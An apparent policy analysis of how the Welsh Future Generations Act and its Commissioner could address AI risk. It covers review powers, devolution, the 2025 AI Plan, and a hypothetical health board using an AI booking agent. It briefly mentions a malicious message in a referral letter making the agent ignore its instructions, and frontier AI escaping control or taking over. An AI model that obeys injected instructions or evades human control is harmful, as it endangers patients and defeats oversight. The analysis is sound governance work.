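In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that sustainability should mean a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-flight. A rocket can stay indefinitely on the launch pad or far out in space, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. Cutting the thrust until it hovers would make the fuel last longer, but the rocket would still crash. Burning fuel faster to escape the Earth's gravity would be better. Bostrom thought a society may likewise need to spend resources or pass through a less stable period if this improves its chances of a lasting good future.

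Bostrom changes the aim of sustainability from meeting needs to preserving humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is then the clearest failure of sustainability, because humanity's trajectory ends. People who think non-existence harms nobody have no particular reason to accept this change.

His idea is closer to the Brundtland tradition than it may seem. The commission described sustainable development as "not a fixed state of harmony, but rather a process of change", and included the direction of technological development in that process. The Act also treats sustainable development as a process, but only for Wales.

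The harder problem is measurement. Friederich and Symons (2022), in *Operationalising sustainability*, describe a dilemma for anyone who wants to use sustainability as a test for investments. Officials can measure a stock of capital, but there is no reason to assume that preserving any particular stock will do most for future welfare. Expanding mines to build wind turbines and batteries, for example, may improve humanity's prospects even though nobody could mine at that rate for ever. If officials instead define sustainability by the path it leads to, as Bostrom does, they have no repeatable procedure for deciding what qualifies. Friederich and Symons recommend narrow measures such as life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions. Under the Act, an auditor could check a council's emissions figures but could hardly certify that Wales was on a safe path through the development of AI.

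Bostrom's rocket analogy also gives no guidance on whether to speed up or delay AI development. Owe and Baum note that advanced AI could threaten humanity but also help against threats such as pandemics, so delaying it has drawbacks as well as benefits. A company that wanted to build AI faster and a campaigner who wanted a pause could both claim to be following the sustainable path.

### Sustainability research and catastrophic risk

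Seth Baum, a researcher at the US-based Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has worked for years on connecting sustainability with human extinction risk. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), which he wrote with Jacob Haqq-Misra, considers whether unsustainable growth could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. It also cautions that human civilisation could collapse from causes unrelated to sustainable development, such as a large asteroid impact.

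Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, combined two fields of research in one framework. Planetary boundaries are limits set at a safe distance from dangerous thresholds in the Earth's natural systems, while research on global catastrophic risk focuses on events that could cause civilisation to collapse permanently. Baum and Handoh proposed separate boundaries for nature and for humanity, and asked whether crossing the first would lead to crossing the second. For example, phosphorus disruption could do great harm to nature without necessarily being a catastrophe for people. The distinction is also useful for AI, since an AI catastrophe could ruin humanity while most ecosystems survived.

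Such work remains unusual. According to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, the two literatures tend not to engage with each other. When Owe and Baum reviewed 82 publications on AI and sustainability in 2021, they found that 66 concerned environmental sustainability and only seven referred to future generations. Of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, 11 mentioned sustainability, and two of those mentioned future generations. Owe and Baum do make the connection, treating an AI takeover as a threat to long-term sustainability. They also regard sustainability as a minimum standard, because a society could satisfy the Brundtland formula for ever while living at bare subsistence.

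### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The extinction puzzle does not arise if anyone survives. Suppose an engineered disease killed 90% of the people in Wales and left the remaining 300,000 without reliable electricity, medicine or food. They and their children would still have needs but be less able to meet them, so the formula would apply without any theory about possible people.

A permanent loss of self-government fits within the duty nearly as easily. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world that falls under a stable totalitarian regime and never escapes. The breach would be obvious if the regime starved its subjects, but there could be one even if it fed and housed them well. Section 5 protects people's ability to meet "their own needs", and people who depend entirely on a ruler or an AI system they cannot remove have lost much of that ability. This reading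 is less certain than the one for the epidemic, because it treats control over one's circumstances as part of the ability to meet needs.

Many measures against extinction would also reduce the risk of these other disasters, so a public body could usually justify them without settling the puzzle. The disagreement matters more when someone has to set priorities. Suppose two programmes cost the same, and one would prevent a disaster that would kill 90% of humanity while the other would prevent an equally likely disaster that would kill everyone. If only the deaths count, the second is worth about 11% more. If the loss of all later generations counts as much as Parfit thought, the second is worth many times more, and the Brundtland formula does not specify which weight to use.

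## What can the Commissioner do, and to whom?

A broad reading of the Act is of little use unless somebody can act on it. The Commissioner is the obvious candidate, because the office's general duty covers anything that threatens future generations' ability to meet their needs. But the Commissioner's powers are narrower than that duty, and the stronger ones apply only to the 55 public bodies.

### Advice and research

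The Commissioner's powers to carry out the general duty, listed in section 19, are mostly to advise and encourage. The Commissioner can spread good practice, encourage bodies to work together, and advise public bodies, public services boards and the Auditor General. A public services board must seek the Commissioner's advice when it prepares its local well-being plan, but nobody has to follow advice given under section 19.

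Section 19(1)(d) extends beyond the public sector. It lets the Commissioner advise or assist "any other person" who, in the Commissioner's opinion, is taking or wishes to take steps that may contribute to the well-being goals. That person could be a charity, a university or a company, and the wording doesn't require them to be in Wales. The "may contribute" test is easy to meet, and an AI company that hopes its systems will help discover medicines would probably meet it.

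The Assembly evidently intended the power for helpers, so it would not cover a company whose work the Commissioner thought purely dangerous. This limit matters less than it might seem, because anybody can write to a company. Section 19(1)(d) adds authority to spend the office's money and staff time on doing so.

The research power in section 19(2) has tighter limits. The Commissioner may study whether the goals and the national indicators (the statistics that ministers use to measure progress) fit the sustainable development principle, the principle itself, including how bodies apply it, and anything related to these subjects that affects the well-being of Wales. A study of how Welsh councils think about the long term when they buy AI products clearly falls within this power. To study whether a frontier system could escape its developer's control, the Commissioner would have to rely on the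 last item and show a link to the principle and an effect on Wales, which is arguable. Evidence would be hard to gather in practice, because section 19 doesn't require anyone to answer a researcher's questions.

### Reviews and the duty to respond

Section 20 lets the Commissioner review how well a public body takes account of the long-term impact of what it does under section 3 to safeguard future generations. The review can cover the body's steps towards its well-being objectives, its progress, and whether it followed the sustainable development principle in setting and pursuing them. One review can cover several bodies, and the Commissioner must publish the report.

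The Commissioner can demand information only during a review, and only from a public body. The body may refuse if another law prevents it from disclosing the information. The Act sets no penalty for a body that refuses without such a reason.

The Commissioner may end the review with recommendations about the body's steps to meet its objectives or about how it should set and pursue them. Section 22 requires the body to take "all reasonable steps" to follow each recommendation unless it "is satisfied that there is good reason" not to, or chooses an alternative course of action on the same subject. The body itself decides whether either exception applies. In its explanatory note on *Sections 20 to 22*, the Welsh Government accepts that a body "may disregard all or part of the recommendation" for good reason. In either case, the body must still publish its reasons and explain any alternative.

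Derek Walker described section 20 to a Senedd committee as "not a strong power, but it is the strongest power that I have". The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report on an inquiry into the Act's first decade, also records him explaining that bodies must respond to his recommendations but need not carry them out. This slightly understates section 22, under which a body must act if it has no reason to object and no alternative in mind.

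Section 21 lets the Commissioner make recommendations about the well-being goals or the national indicators, but only when advising the Welsh Ministers, and the Commissioner must publish them. A Commissioner who wanted a goal that named dangerous technology would use this power to ask for one. Ministers would have no duty to act on the request, because the duty to take reasonable steps covers only recommendations from a review. They would arguably have to answer publicly, because the separate duty to publish a response refers more loosely to "a recommendation made by the Commissioner".

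The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales states in its FAQ that the Commissioner cannot sanction public bodies or overturn their decisions. The office does not investigate individual complaints, fund legal cases or hear further appeals on planning decisions. It says that commissioners can regulate, champion a group of people or promote a principle, and that the Future Generations Commissioner only promotes a principle. The Welsh Language Commissioner, by comparison, does all three.

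### A health board that deploys an AI agent

Suppose a Welsh health board wants to use an AI agent to manage outpatient appointments. An agent can act through other software as well as answer questions. This one would read referral letters, judge their urgency, book clinics and message patients. An American company built the underlying model, and a smaller British firm sells the agent.

The Commissioner can use the advice power in section 19(1)(a) while the board is still deciding. The Commissioner could suggest starting with one clinic, having a member of staff approve every cancellation, and planning for the agent to fail or the supplier to withdraw it. The Commissioner could also encourage the board to work with Digital Health and Care Wales, which Minnis lists as a public body alongside the health boards. The board can ignore this advice.

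If it does, the review power in section 20 applies. The Commissioner has to connect the purchase to the board's work under section 3, which shouldn't be difficult if the board has an objective on timely care and treats the agent as a step towards it. A board that bought the agent purely to save on administration, and never linked it to an objective, could argue that the purchase was outside a review's scope. The Commissioner could answer that integration, one of the five ways of working, required the board to consider how its objectives affected one another, including any objective about staff or finances.

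The Commissioner can also require information, but only from the board. The board would have to hand over its risk assessment, its records of the agent's errors and probably the contract. It would withhold patient records that data protection law forbids it to disclose, and it might claim that it owed the supplier a legal duty of confidence over some technical documents.

The Commissioner cannot use this power against the supplier or the American developer. An important question about an agent like this is whether a malicious message hidden in a referral letter could make it ignore its instructions. If the developer had tested for that and the board had never asked for the results, the Commissioner could criticise the board but could not compel the developer to disclose them.

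The Commissioner might then recommend, under section 20(4), that a member of staff approve every cancellation. Section 22 requires the board to respond. It might reply that checking every cancellation would eliminate the savings, and that staff will check one in twenty instead. This is an alternative course of action on the same subject, so if the board publishes its reasons, it has complied with section 22, even if the Commissioner thinks one in twenty is far too few.

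The process could well make the board's use of the agent safer, but it would not change the underlying model or how other organisations use it. The board could affect the developer's conduct only as a customer, for example by refusing to buy agents from developers that would not share their safety tests. One health board is a very small customer, so a single review of all the health boards, followed by a common purchasing rule, would have more influence. Even then, a large developer could decide that selling to Wales was not worth the effort of complying.

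### A company that trains a model outside Wales

Suppose a company in California is training a model more capable than any before it, and the Commissioner has seen credible evidence of weak safeguards. No Welsh public body is a customer of the company.

Section 19(1)(a) does not apply, because the company is not a public body. Section 19(1)(d) may apply, if the Commissioner thinks some of the company's work could contribute to the goals. The Commissioner could then write to the company and urge it to delay the model's release until outside testers had finished their work. The company would have no duty to reply. The Commissioner might also use the research power to study what such a model could mean for Wales, but would have to rely on published material and information people volunteered.

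The Commissioner also cannot review the company under section 20, and therefore cannot demand documents or make recommendations that section 22 would require the company to answer.

The Commissioner could instead try to act through the Welsh Ministers, who are a public body. The Commissioner could review whether ministers had considered frontier AI when they set their objectives, and could recommend that they press the UK Government to make safety testing compulsory. Sections 20 and 22 would apply in full. Ministers could decline, arguing that the subject is reserved to Westminster, and the Commissioner could reply that asking another government to act is not legislating.

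If Welsh ministers agreed with the Commissioner's recommendation, they would write to the UK Government. The UK Government would not have to reply under the Act, because no UK department is on the Act's list of public bodies. Even if it were sympathetic, it might have little control over a training run in California, though it could set conditions for selling the model in Britain. The recommendation would therefore depend on both governments choosing to act, and then on the company giving way.

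The Commissioner comes closer to reaching such a company only when the company wants something from Wales, such as a contract, a grant or a building site. A Welsh body then has a decision to make, and the Commissioner can advise or review that body. In November 2026 the Commissioner called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales (*Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*), but sections 19 to 22 give the Commissioner no power to order one.

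### How reviews have worked

Only two section 20 reviews had been carried out in a decade when the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee reported in March 2026, both by the first Commissioner, Sophie Howe. The earlier review examined how nine public bodies spent £6.3 billion a year on buildings, goods and services. According to the news site Wales247, Howe concluded that the money was often not serving future generations' interests and that the Welsh Government was failing to show joined-up leadership. Purchasing has some bearing on AI because it is the main way Welsh public bodies deal with technology companies.

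Howe's other review, which began on 31 January 2022, examined the Welsh Government. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Welcome to the review into how the Welsh Government implements the Well-being* says the review drew on government documents and more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and outsiders. Howe found that officials were proud of the Act but that some understood how to apply it better than others. Many saw repeated crises and a lack of capacity as obstacles to long-term thinking. Progress had depended more on committed leaders than on established procedures, and the government was not making full use of the checks it already had.

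The review ended with one recommendation, that the Welsh Government keep improving its use of the Act and publish a plan for doing so, with timescales and annual progress reports. Howe and the First Minister had agreed to work together, and the Commissioner's office produced a self-assessment tool that any organisation could use.

This was a mild result for the office's strongest power. The recommendation concerned how ministers and officials made decisions, not any particular policy, partly because the Act ties recommendations to objectives and the principle. A similar review of AI would probably recommend that a body improve its procedures for assessing new technology, rather than that it reject a particular system.

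Walker's first review, the third under the Act, is called Project Ynni, after the Welsh word for energy. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reported in July that he intended to examine how Welsh ministers and public bodies could plan energy in a way that did more for communities. After consulting over the summer, he removed ministers from the review and narrowed it to six councils, from Anglesey to Newport, and the four corporate joint committees, which are regional partnerships for economic development.

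The question in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Welcome to the review of energy policy and decision-making in Wales* is how these ten bodies can use their land, planning duties, investments and purchasing to support renewable energy schemes that benefit local people. Wales has a target of 100% renewable electricity by 2035 and is not on track to meet it. Project Ynni has yet to recommend anything. Evidence sessions were due to begin in November 2026, and the office plans to write up its findings between April and June 2027, by which time Walker will have served more than four years of a seven-year term.

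Money explains some of the delay. Howe told the committee that reviews were expensive and that Commissioners relied on ministers to fund them. The office used to build up reserves for years when it planned a review, but Walker said a change in accounting rules had stopped this. The committee called the situation "unacceptable", partly because a government that controls the budget could discourage a Commissioner from criticising it. For Project Ynni, Walker's office ruled out a detailed review of all 55 bodies because of its scale and the resources it would need. Joe Rossiter of the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, is doing most of the project's research and analysis. The institute had told the committee that section 20 was rarely used and needed a lot of resources, and that it was unclear whether past reviews had changed anything.

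### Whether courts enforce the duties

They have not done so yet. A person who wants a court to review a public authority's decision must first get permission by showing that the case is arguable. *Future generations law 'lacks teeth and funding'* (Haines, 2025) reports written evidence from Walker, who understood that none of the very few attempts to use the Act had got past this stage. He also called judicial review "difficult and costly". Food Sense Wales, a charity, told the Senedd committee about failed attempts to use the Act against planning decisions on fast food outlets.

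The best-known case is *Blackmore v Neath Port Talbot*, a 2019 challenge to a school closure in which Mrs Justice Lambert described the duty as vague and aspirational. According to Stokes and Smyth, who cite a BBC report of her remarks, she did not find it arguable that the Act does more than set a "high-level target duty" towards a class of people. A target duty obliges an authority to aim at a result for the population without entitling any individual to it. Lambert relied on a House of Lords decision about the London borough of Barnet, in which the judges took a similar view of a council's general duty towards children in need. On that approach, a parent cannot use the Act to keep a child's school open, and a patient could not use it to stop a health board deploying an AI agent.

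Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, agreed that the Act "as presently interpreted" was aspirational legislation. The word "presently" implies that the interpretation could change, and Stokes and Smyth build on this by pointing out that the Assembly could have excluded the courts from the subject but did not.

Apart from the duties to publish objectives and consider the five ways of working, their most promising candidate for enforcement is the duty to take all reasonable steps to meet the objectives. A court would normally intervene only if the body had behaved so unreasonably that no sensible authority could have done the same, and claimants rarely meet that standard. But each body must also publish a statement of how it intends to meet its objectives, which would give a judge a definite standard if the body flagrantly acted against it.

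In the health board case, a claimant would have a better argument than the one in *Blackmore* if the board had published a commitment that staff would approve every cancellation, then let the agent cancel appointments alone. The same would be true if the board had ignored a section 20 recommendation and never published a response, because a court could easily check whether a response existed. Both arguments are untested. Neither would help against a developer, because judicial review under the Act would concern the public body's decision.

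### Teeth or persuasion

Critics have complained that the Act lacks teeth for almost as long as it has existed. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the Senedd who helped scrutinise the original Bill, told the committee in June 2025 that failing to give it "proper teeth" had been "a mistake right from the beginning". Haines reports that he thought the Act risked becoming a tick-box exercise. At the same hearing Caer Smyth, who co-wrote the article with Stokes, said it was unclear which right the Act gave individuals against a public body. The association of Welsh councils, whose members have to obey the Act, complained that it had no obvious way to test whether decisions were advancing the goals and no consequences if they weren't.

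Calvin Jones, an environmental economist, told the committee that both Commissioners had told him naming and shaming was their only "big stick", and that they were reluctant to use it. He explained that when a Commissioner starts to behave like an auditor, public bodies respond as they do to auditors, by playing games and ticking boxes. He also thought it laughable to expect an office with £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends £30 billion.

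Defenders of the Act mostly accept that the powers are weak and argue that this was the right choice. Jane Hutt, the Welsh minister responsible for the Act at the time, called the absence of enforceable individual rights an "intentional policy choice". Jane Davidson, who proposed the original law, saw it as a constitutional framework and opposed adding penalties. Several public bodies feared that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with defensive compliance. Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, two researchers who gave evidence to the committee, cited Israel's commissioner for future generations as an example of what can happen to an over-powerful office. That commissioner could delay legislation, and the post lasted a single term.

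There is some evidence that persuasion works. Howe told the committee that the threat of a section 20 review had sometimes been enough to make bodies act. In *A year of impact powering change*, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reports that 37 public bodies have adopted or accepted a recommendation to work more closely with communities on local energy schemes, and that 32 have committed to mapping how much they spend on prevention. None of this came from a completed section 20 review, so section 22 did not require the bodies to comply. However, these are the office's own figures and they count promises, and a council can accept a recommendation about collaboration without giving up anything it wanted to do.

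The committee found opinion fairly evenly split, and proposed that the next government consider letting the Commissioner bring legal challenges. This dispute matters less for AI risk because it is about how firmly the Commissioner should hold to account bodies that the Act already binds. A power to fine councils would make no difference to the company in California. The Commissioner could still try to persuade such a company, but without the relationship that helps persuasion succeed in Wales, where bodies deal with the office year after year, share its legal duties and care what it publishes about them.

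Even within Wales, it is hard to tell how well persuasion works. The usual example is the M4 relief road, a proposed motorway around Newport that Howe had opposed. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in June 2019, and supporters of the Act often count this as a success. But Jones told the committee that Drakeford did not give the Act as a reason in his decision letter. Drakeford cited the cost and said he took a different view of the environmental damage.

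Jones wondered whether the Act was left out deliberately, in case a refusal based on it gave the road's supporters grounds for judicial review. A cautious government lawyer might have advised this, although a challenge would not have looked promising, since the BBC had reported Lambert's dismissive remarks about the Act only a few weeks earlier. The simpler explanation is that the road was very expensive and Drakeford did not think it was worth the environmental damage. The Act and Howe's campaign may have made him give more weight to that damage, but nobody can tell from the letter. Jones thought the Act had mattered elsewhere, and found it hard to imagine the same government introducing a default 20mph speed limit without it.

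The road returned to the agenda in 2026, seven years after Drakeford's decision and under a different government. On 6 October, ahead of a Welsh Government announcement about the motorway, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" and pointed to that summer's extreme heat and wildfires (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). In a second statement that day, Walker said the government's transport plans must pass a "future generations test" (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026). The Act gives the Commissioner no way to impose such a test on a road scheme.

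## How much AI policy is made in Wales, and has the Act shaped it?

The Commissioner's stronger powers apply only to Welsh public bodies, so the Act can do little more about AI than those bodies can. The most powerful of them is the Welsh Government, whose authority over AI depends on a devolution statute that does not mention AI.

### Reserved and devolved powers

Under the *Government of Wales Act 2006*, the Senedd can legislate on devolved matters, which are all subjects that Schedule 7A does not reserve to the UK Parliament. The schedule runs to about 200 paragraphs and lists the reserved matters, including the currency and dangerous dogs.

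Artificial intelligence is not on the list of matters reserved to the UK Parliament, although the Welsh Government wrote in the impact assessment for its AI plan that "AI policy is reserved to the UK government". That statement is nearly right for frontier AI, because most of the reasons for regulating AI companies are themselves reserved matters. A provision of a Senedd Act has no legal force if it relates to a reserved matter, and courts decide what it relates to by looking at its purpose in light of its effects.

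Suppose a member of the Senedd proposed a bill requiring independent tests of every frontier model before its developer could offer it in Wales. If the bill aimed to protect the model's users, it would fall under the reservation on the safety of services supplied to consumers, and perhaps the one on product safety. If it aimed to stop somebody from using the model to make a pathogen, it would relate to national security or the control of biological weapons, which are also reserved. A bill to prevent AI-assisted fraud would fall under the reservation on the prevention of crime, and one to limit a developer's market power would fall under the reservation on competition.

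The bill's sponsor could reply that its real purpose was public health, which the schedule does not reserve. That argument has some chance for a bill about AI-assisted disease. But the bill would have to avoid every reservation, including the one for the main part of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which covers risks to the public from what people do at work. A court would probably see the bill as a safety rule for a commercial service. Even if the court upheld it, the bill could apply only in relation to Wales, so it might keep a model off the Welsh market but could not govern how a company in California trained it.

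The table below shows where the main powers lie. Several of the devolved subjects have reserved parts.

| Subject | Position | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| National security and weapons of mass destruction | Reserved | Misuse of frontier systems in attacks |
| Internet services and encryption | Reserved | Rules for AI services delivered online |
| Protection of personal data | Reserved | Use of people's data to train and run AI systems |
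| Safety of products and consumer services | Reserved | Testing of models before sale |
| Imports and exports | Reserved, with exceptions mainly for food, plants and animals | Trade in AI chips and model files |
| Competition and company regulation | Reserved | Concentration of economic power |
| Employment rights | Almost entirely reserved | AI in hiring and managing staff |
| Health services | Devolved, but medicines and the regulation of health professions are reserved | AI in diagnosis and patient care |
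| Education | Devolved | AI in schools, and AI skills |
| Planning | Mostly devolved | Sites for data centres |
| Economic development | Partly devolved; economic policy and the regulation of harmful subsidies are reserved | Grants and other help for AI companies |
| Purchasing by Welsh authorities | Devolved | Conditions in contracts for AI systems |

Planning is the devolved power most relevant to the dispute over AI data centres. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has called for a pause on these data centres.

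Purchasing may be a more useful way to influence developers. Under paragraph 194, the schedule does not stop the Senedd from giving procurement duties to devolved Welsh authorities. The Senedd could probably require health boards and councils to buy AI agents only from developers that disclose their safety tests, although international trade agreements might limit how strict this rule could be. It could also make these authorities publish a list of the AI systems they use, because the reservation on public access to information has an exception for Welsh public authorities.

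The schedule limits the laws the Senedd can pass, but Welsh ministers can still ask the UK Government for stricter rules on frontier AI. If the UK joined a treaty on the subject, the Senedd could also legislate to implement it, because the reservation of international relations does not cover implementing treaty obligations.

### Oversight at UK level

No UK regulator licenses frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models, largely by agreement with their developers. It is a research body and cannot block a release. Existing regulators apply their own laws to AI, with the Information Commissioner's Office covering personal data and Ofcom covering online safety.

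The UK Government promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 to seek legislation placing requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. When the Welsh Government published its AI plan in November 2025, Westminster had kept responsibility for regulating these developers but had not passed a law to do so.

This makes it harder for Welsh ministers to argue that they can leave AI risk to the UK Government. They cannot fill the gap themselves, but they could press the UK Government to fill it, and the Act gives them a reason to. They promised in their plan to work with the UK Government, including by "helping to shape AI regulation", but did not say what they wanted the regulation to contain.

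### What the AI Plan covers

The previous, Labour-led Welsh Government published the *AI Plan for Wales*, the first such plan for the country, in November 2025. Its four parts cover economic growth, education, equitable delivery, and "excellence and trust" in public services. Most of the plan is about getting people to use AI. Ministers wanted Wales to become a leading place to try out AI in public services, especially in health, education and local government.

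The plan discusses several risks, including biased algorithms, breaches of privacy, the exclusion of people who are offline, and damage to public trust. In schools, ministers wanted AI to support human contact rather than replace it. In health and social care, they wanted patients to feel confident that trained professionals would still provide their care.

Neither the plan nor its impact assessment discusses the misuse of frontier AI to cause serious harm, or the loss of human control over it. The closest the plan comes is a promise of "horizon scanning", a regular search for early signs of change, so that planning can respond to "emerging AI capabilities". Such a search could detect dangerous capabilities, but ministers did not direct anyone to look for them. The plan treats cybersecurity mainly as a Welsh industry that might attract investment, and does not address whether AI could make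 cyberattacks on Welsh services more common.

Ministers promised to align with the EU's AI Act where appropriate, and described it as sorting AI systems into four levels of risk. They left out its separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which are the part of the EU law most relevant to AI risk.

The omissions may be because the plan came from people whose job was to improve public services and the economy, and who wrote about the risks they expected to meet in that work. Ministers might instead point out that frontier AI is largely a reserved matter, but this seems a weaker explanation, since employment rights and personal data are reserved too and the plan deals with fair work and privacy at some length. AI risk was also not an obscure subject by then, as the UK had hosted an international summit on it at Bletchley Park two years earlier.

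### What ministers promised

Many of the plan's commitments are to encourage, promote or explore. One of the firmest is to require public services to use AI accountably and transparently, with "the right governance and safeguards in place". The Welsh Government also promised guidance for councils and other bodies, an evaluation of the AI tools that some public services use to transcribe conversations, and a shared platform for testing AI.

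It would also maintain a register of AI systems in use across the Welsh public sector. This could be the most useful commitment for AI risk, though ministers presented it as a transparency measure. If a developer announced that attackers had found a way to take over one of its models, officials could use a good register to find every hospital and council that relied on the model and warn them the same day. To allow this, the register would have to record the underlying model as well as the product's name and supplier, but the plan does not specify what the register should contain.

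None of these commitments has a deadline. Some of the immediate actions had funding, but ministers accepted that the whole vision would need significant investment. They left public bodies, charities, businesses and universities to work out how to deliver much of it. The commitments concern how organisations in Wales use AI, and none would require a developer to change how it builds or tests a frontier system.

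### How officials applied the Act

The Welsh Government organised much of the plan's impact assessment around the Act's five ways of working, so the assessment shows fairly directly what officials thought the Act required of AI policy.

Under the heading "Long term", officials wrote that because of the Act, "every decision on AI development and adoption" must consider its effect on future generations. The law is much narrower, because the Act binds only the public bodies it lists. It applies when a health board adopts an AI system but not when a private hospital adopts one or a company develops one. The officials then described how AI could contribute to the well-being goals but identified no long-term drawbacks to weigh against the short-term benefits.

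In the section on prevention, the duty to stop problems early, officials focus mainly on the risk that Wales will have too little AI. The first of its five paragraphs acknowledges that AI has risks, but its only example of planning for them is collecting data in both Welsh and English. The second warns that Wales "risks being left behind" if it invests too little. The other three promote Wales as a place for AI innovation and describe two AI Growth Zones, areas the UK Government has designated for faster building of large data centres.

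This argument has some merit, since patients lose out if a hospital fails to adopt a tool that detects cancer earlier, and a struggling economy would leave the next generation with less to spend on its own needs. The Act allows ministers to take these losses into account. But prevention also covers problems that AI itself might cause, and on these the assessment contains little more than a general sentence, under "Involvement", about the workforce, human rights, the environment and wider society.

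In a later part of the assessment, officials had to set out the plan's most significant positive and negative effects. They described benefits for public services, jobs, skills and the Welsh language. The only negative effect they identified was that careless use of AI could increase carbon emissions. The Act singles out climate change, so officials who worked with it may have found this risk the easiest to see.

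They also set out how the plan would contribute to the well-being goals, mentioning prosperity, resilience, health, equality, communities and the Welsh language, but not the goal of a globally responsible Wales. Under that goal, they could naturally have asked whether Welsh support for AI companies and data centres might affect people elsewhere.

### Whether the Act changed anything

The Act clearly affected how officials presented the plan, but it is harder to show that the Act affected what they decided. The assessment does not describe any proposal that officials dropped or altered because of its effect on future generations, and does not compare the plan with a slower or more cautious one.

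The plan's attention to fairness, public involvement and the Welsh language is what one would expect from the Act, but most of these features have other explanations as well. Wales has a separate law on social partnership, under which government works with unions and employers, and the plan draws on guidance about AI at work that came out of that system. Wales also has a long-standing target of a million Welsh speakers. Scotland had no law like the Act when it adopted a strategy for "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" AI in 2021, so a small country can reach much the same position without one.

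Language policy has given Wales some direct dealings with AI developers. In September 2026 the Welsh Government was providing data and expertise to Cosine, a London company, to improve its Lumen model's Welsh, according to *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again* (Peters, 2026). The government had made a similar arrangement with OpenAI two years earlier. Ministers could in principle ask for something in return, such as access to safety information, but they would have little influence because a large developer can release a model without good Welsh and lose very few customers.

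The Act could still affect AI policy. Ministers who took its long-term and prevention duties seriously could have asked what would happen to Welsh hospitals if AI made cyberattacks much cheaper, and put the answer in the plan. Section 5 would have supported this but did not require it, and a court would be unlikely to object to an assessment that addressed all five ways of working, even if it addressed some of them poorly.

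### The advisory groups

Ministers had set up a Strategic AI Advisory Group to provide independent advice. According to the plan, the group advises on the adoption of AI across the Welsh public sector and advocates responsible innovation.

The impact assessment gives its members' affiliations:

- Wales TUC, the federation of Welsh trade unions
- the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, together with Cambridge University
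- Kainos and CGI, two IT companies
- the insurer Admiral
- Microsoft UK
- the European AI Forum, an association of AI business groups
- Responsible AI UK, a research programme
- the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank

The members are unpaid volunteers in the sense that they serve in a "personal and voluntary capacity", and they do not represent these organisations.

This is a reasonable group to advise a government on buying and using AI. None of the members' organisations specialises in testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but affiliation is only a rough guide to expertise, and some members may know a good deal about frontier systems. One member works at Microsoft's UK arm, and Microsoft is building a data centre in Newport. That matters if the group advises on data centres, although it doesn't make the member's advice wrong.

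In January 2026 a member of the Senedd asked how the government was preparing for the water that AI data centres would use. The economy minister replied that a "newly established" group would advise on the responsible and ethical use of AI, including its environmental effects (Senedd, 2026). This widened the group's subject from public services to the environment, but it still did not include AI risk.

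The group's main known output is the help it gave officials in developing the AI Plan. A second body, the AI Leadership Group for Wales, also took part. It consists largely of public service organisations, such as Public Health Wales, Transport for Wales and three councils, and its job is to spread guidance and good practice. The Commissioner's office and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, are also members. Neither group's remit would make it the obvious source of advice for a Welsh minister on whether a frontier system was dangerous.

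### Ministers' well-being objectives

The AI Plan is government policy, and the Act did not require ministers to produce it. The Act does require them to set well-being objectives. A new government has six months after a Senedd election to do so, according to *Cymru Can* (2026), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' briefing for the ministers who took office after the May 2026 election.

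The previous government set ten objectives in June 2021 (Welsh Government, *Programme for government 2021 to 2026*). None named AI, though one was to build an economy around fair work, sustainability and the industries of the future. The new government, led by Plaid Cymru, published its Programme for Government on 22 September 2026, within the six months (Jones, 2026, *New Welsh Government sets out priorities for four-year Senedd term*).

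Earlier statements by the Welsh Government and Plaid Cymru suggest that AI risk was not a leading concern. The priorities in the Welsh Government's *Delivering the first 100 days progress report May to August 2026* (2026) included shorter waiting lists, affordable childcare, better-paid jobs, higher school standards and less child poverty. In its digital policy, Plaid Cymru promised to develop the semiconductor industry in south Wales, secure local jobs and business from "data campuses" and encourage ethical innovation.

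An objective can bring AI within the Act without mentioning AI. If ministers set an objective on waiting lists and then pay for AI agents to book appointments, the Commissioner can review whether they considered the long-term effects. Loss of control over a frontier system has no obvious connection to objectives like waiting lists or childcare, so ministers would have to choose to address it, either in its own objective or in a broader one on security or preparedness.

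### Trends reports and indicators

The Future Trends Report could influence councils more than ministers' objectives do, because council officers consult it when choosing their council's objectives, as officers in Swansea did. The last edition appeared in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to AI now.

Ministers must publish the next Future Trends Report within 12 months of the Senedd election, by May 2027. The Future Generations Commissioner's team is helping through Hwb Dyfodol, a programme that trains people in Wales to think systematically about the future. The timing is good, because the Commissioner expects councils to hold elections and probably review their well-being plans in 2027. If the report explained how AI might affect cyberattacks or biological threats, council officers would have an official Welsh source to cite. They would have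 to find that evidence themselves if the report covered only jobs and skills, and few would have the time.

The Act also requires ministers to set national indicators, and these have little to do with AI. The closest one measures digital inclusion, meaning people's ability to get online and use digital services. The Welsh Government's annual progress report, *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* (2025), covers income, health, pollution, crime and much else, but AI is not among its key findings.

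This is partly because AI risk is hard to measure. Nobody has reliable statistics on the chance that humans will lose control of an AI system, and a separate figure for Wales would make no sense. But section 10 of the Act allows qualitative as well as quantitative indicators, and ministers could measure how well Wales has prepared. They might track how many public bodies could run essential services for two weeks without their computers, or the share of AI systems on the new register whose suppliers have disclosed their safety tests.

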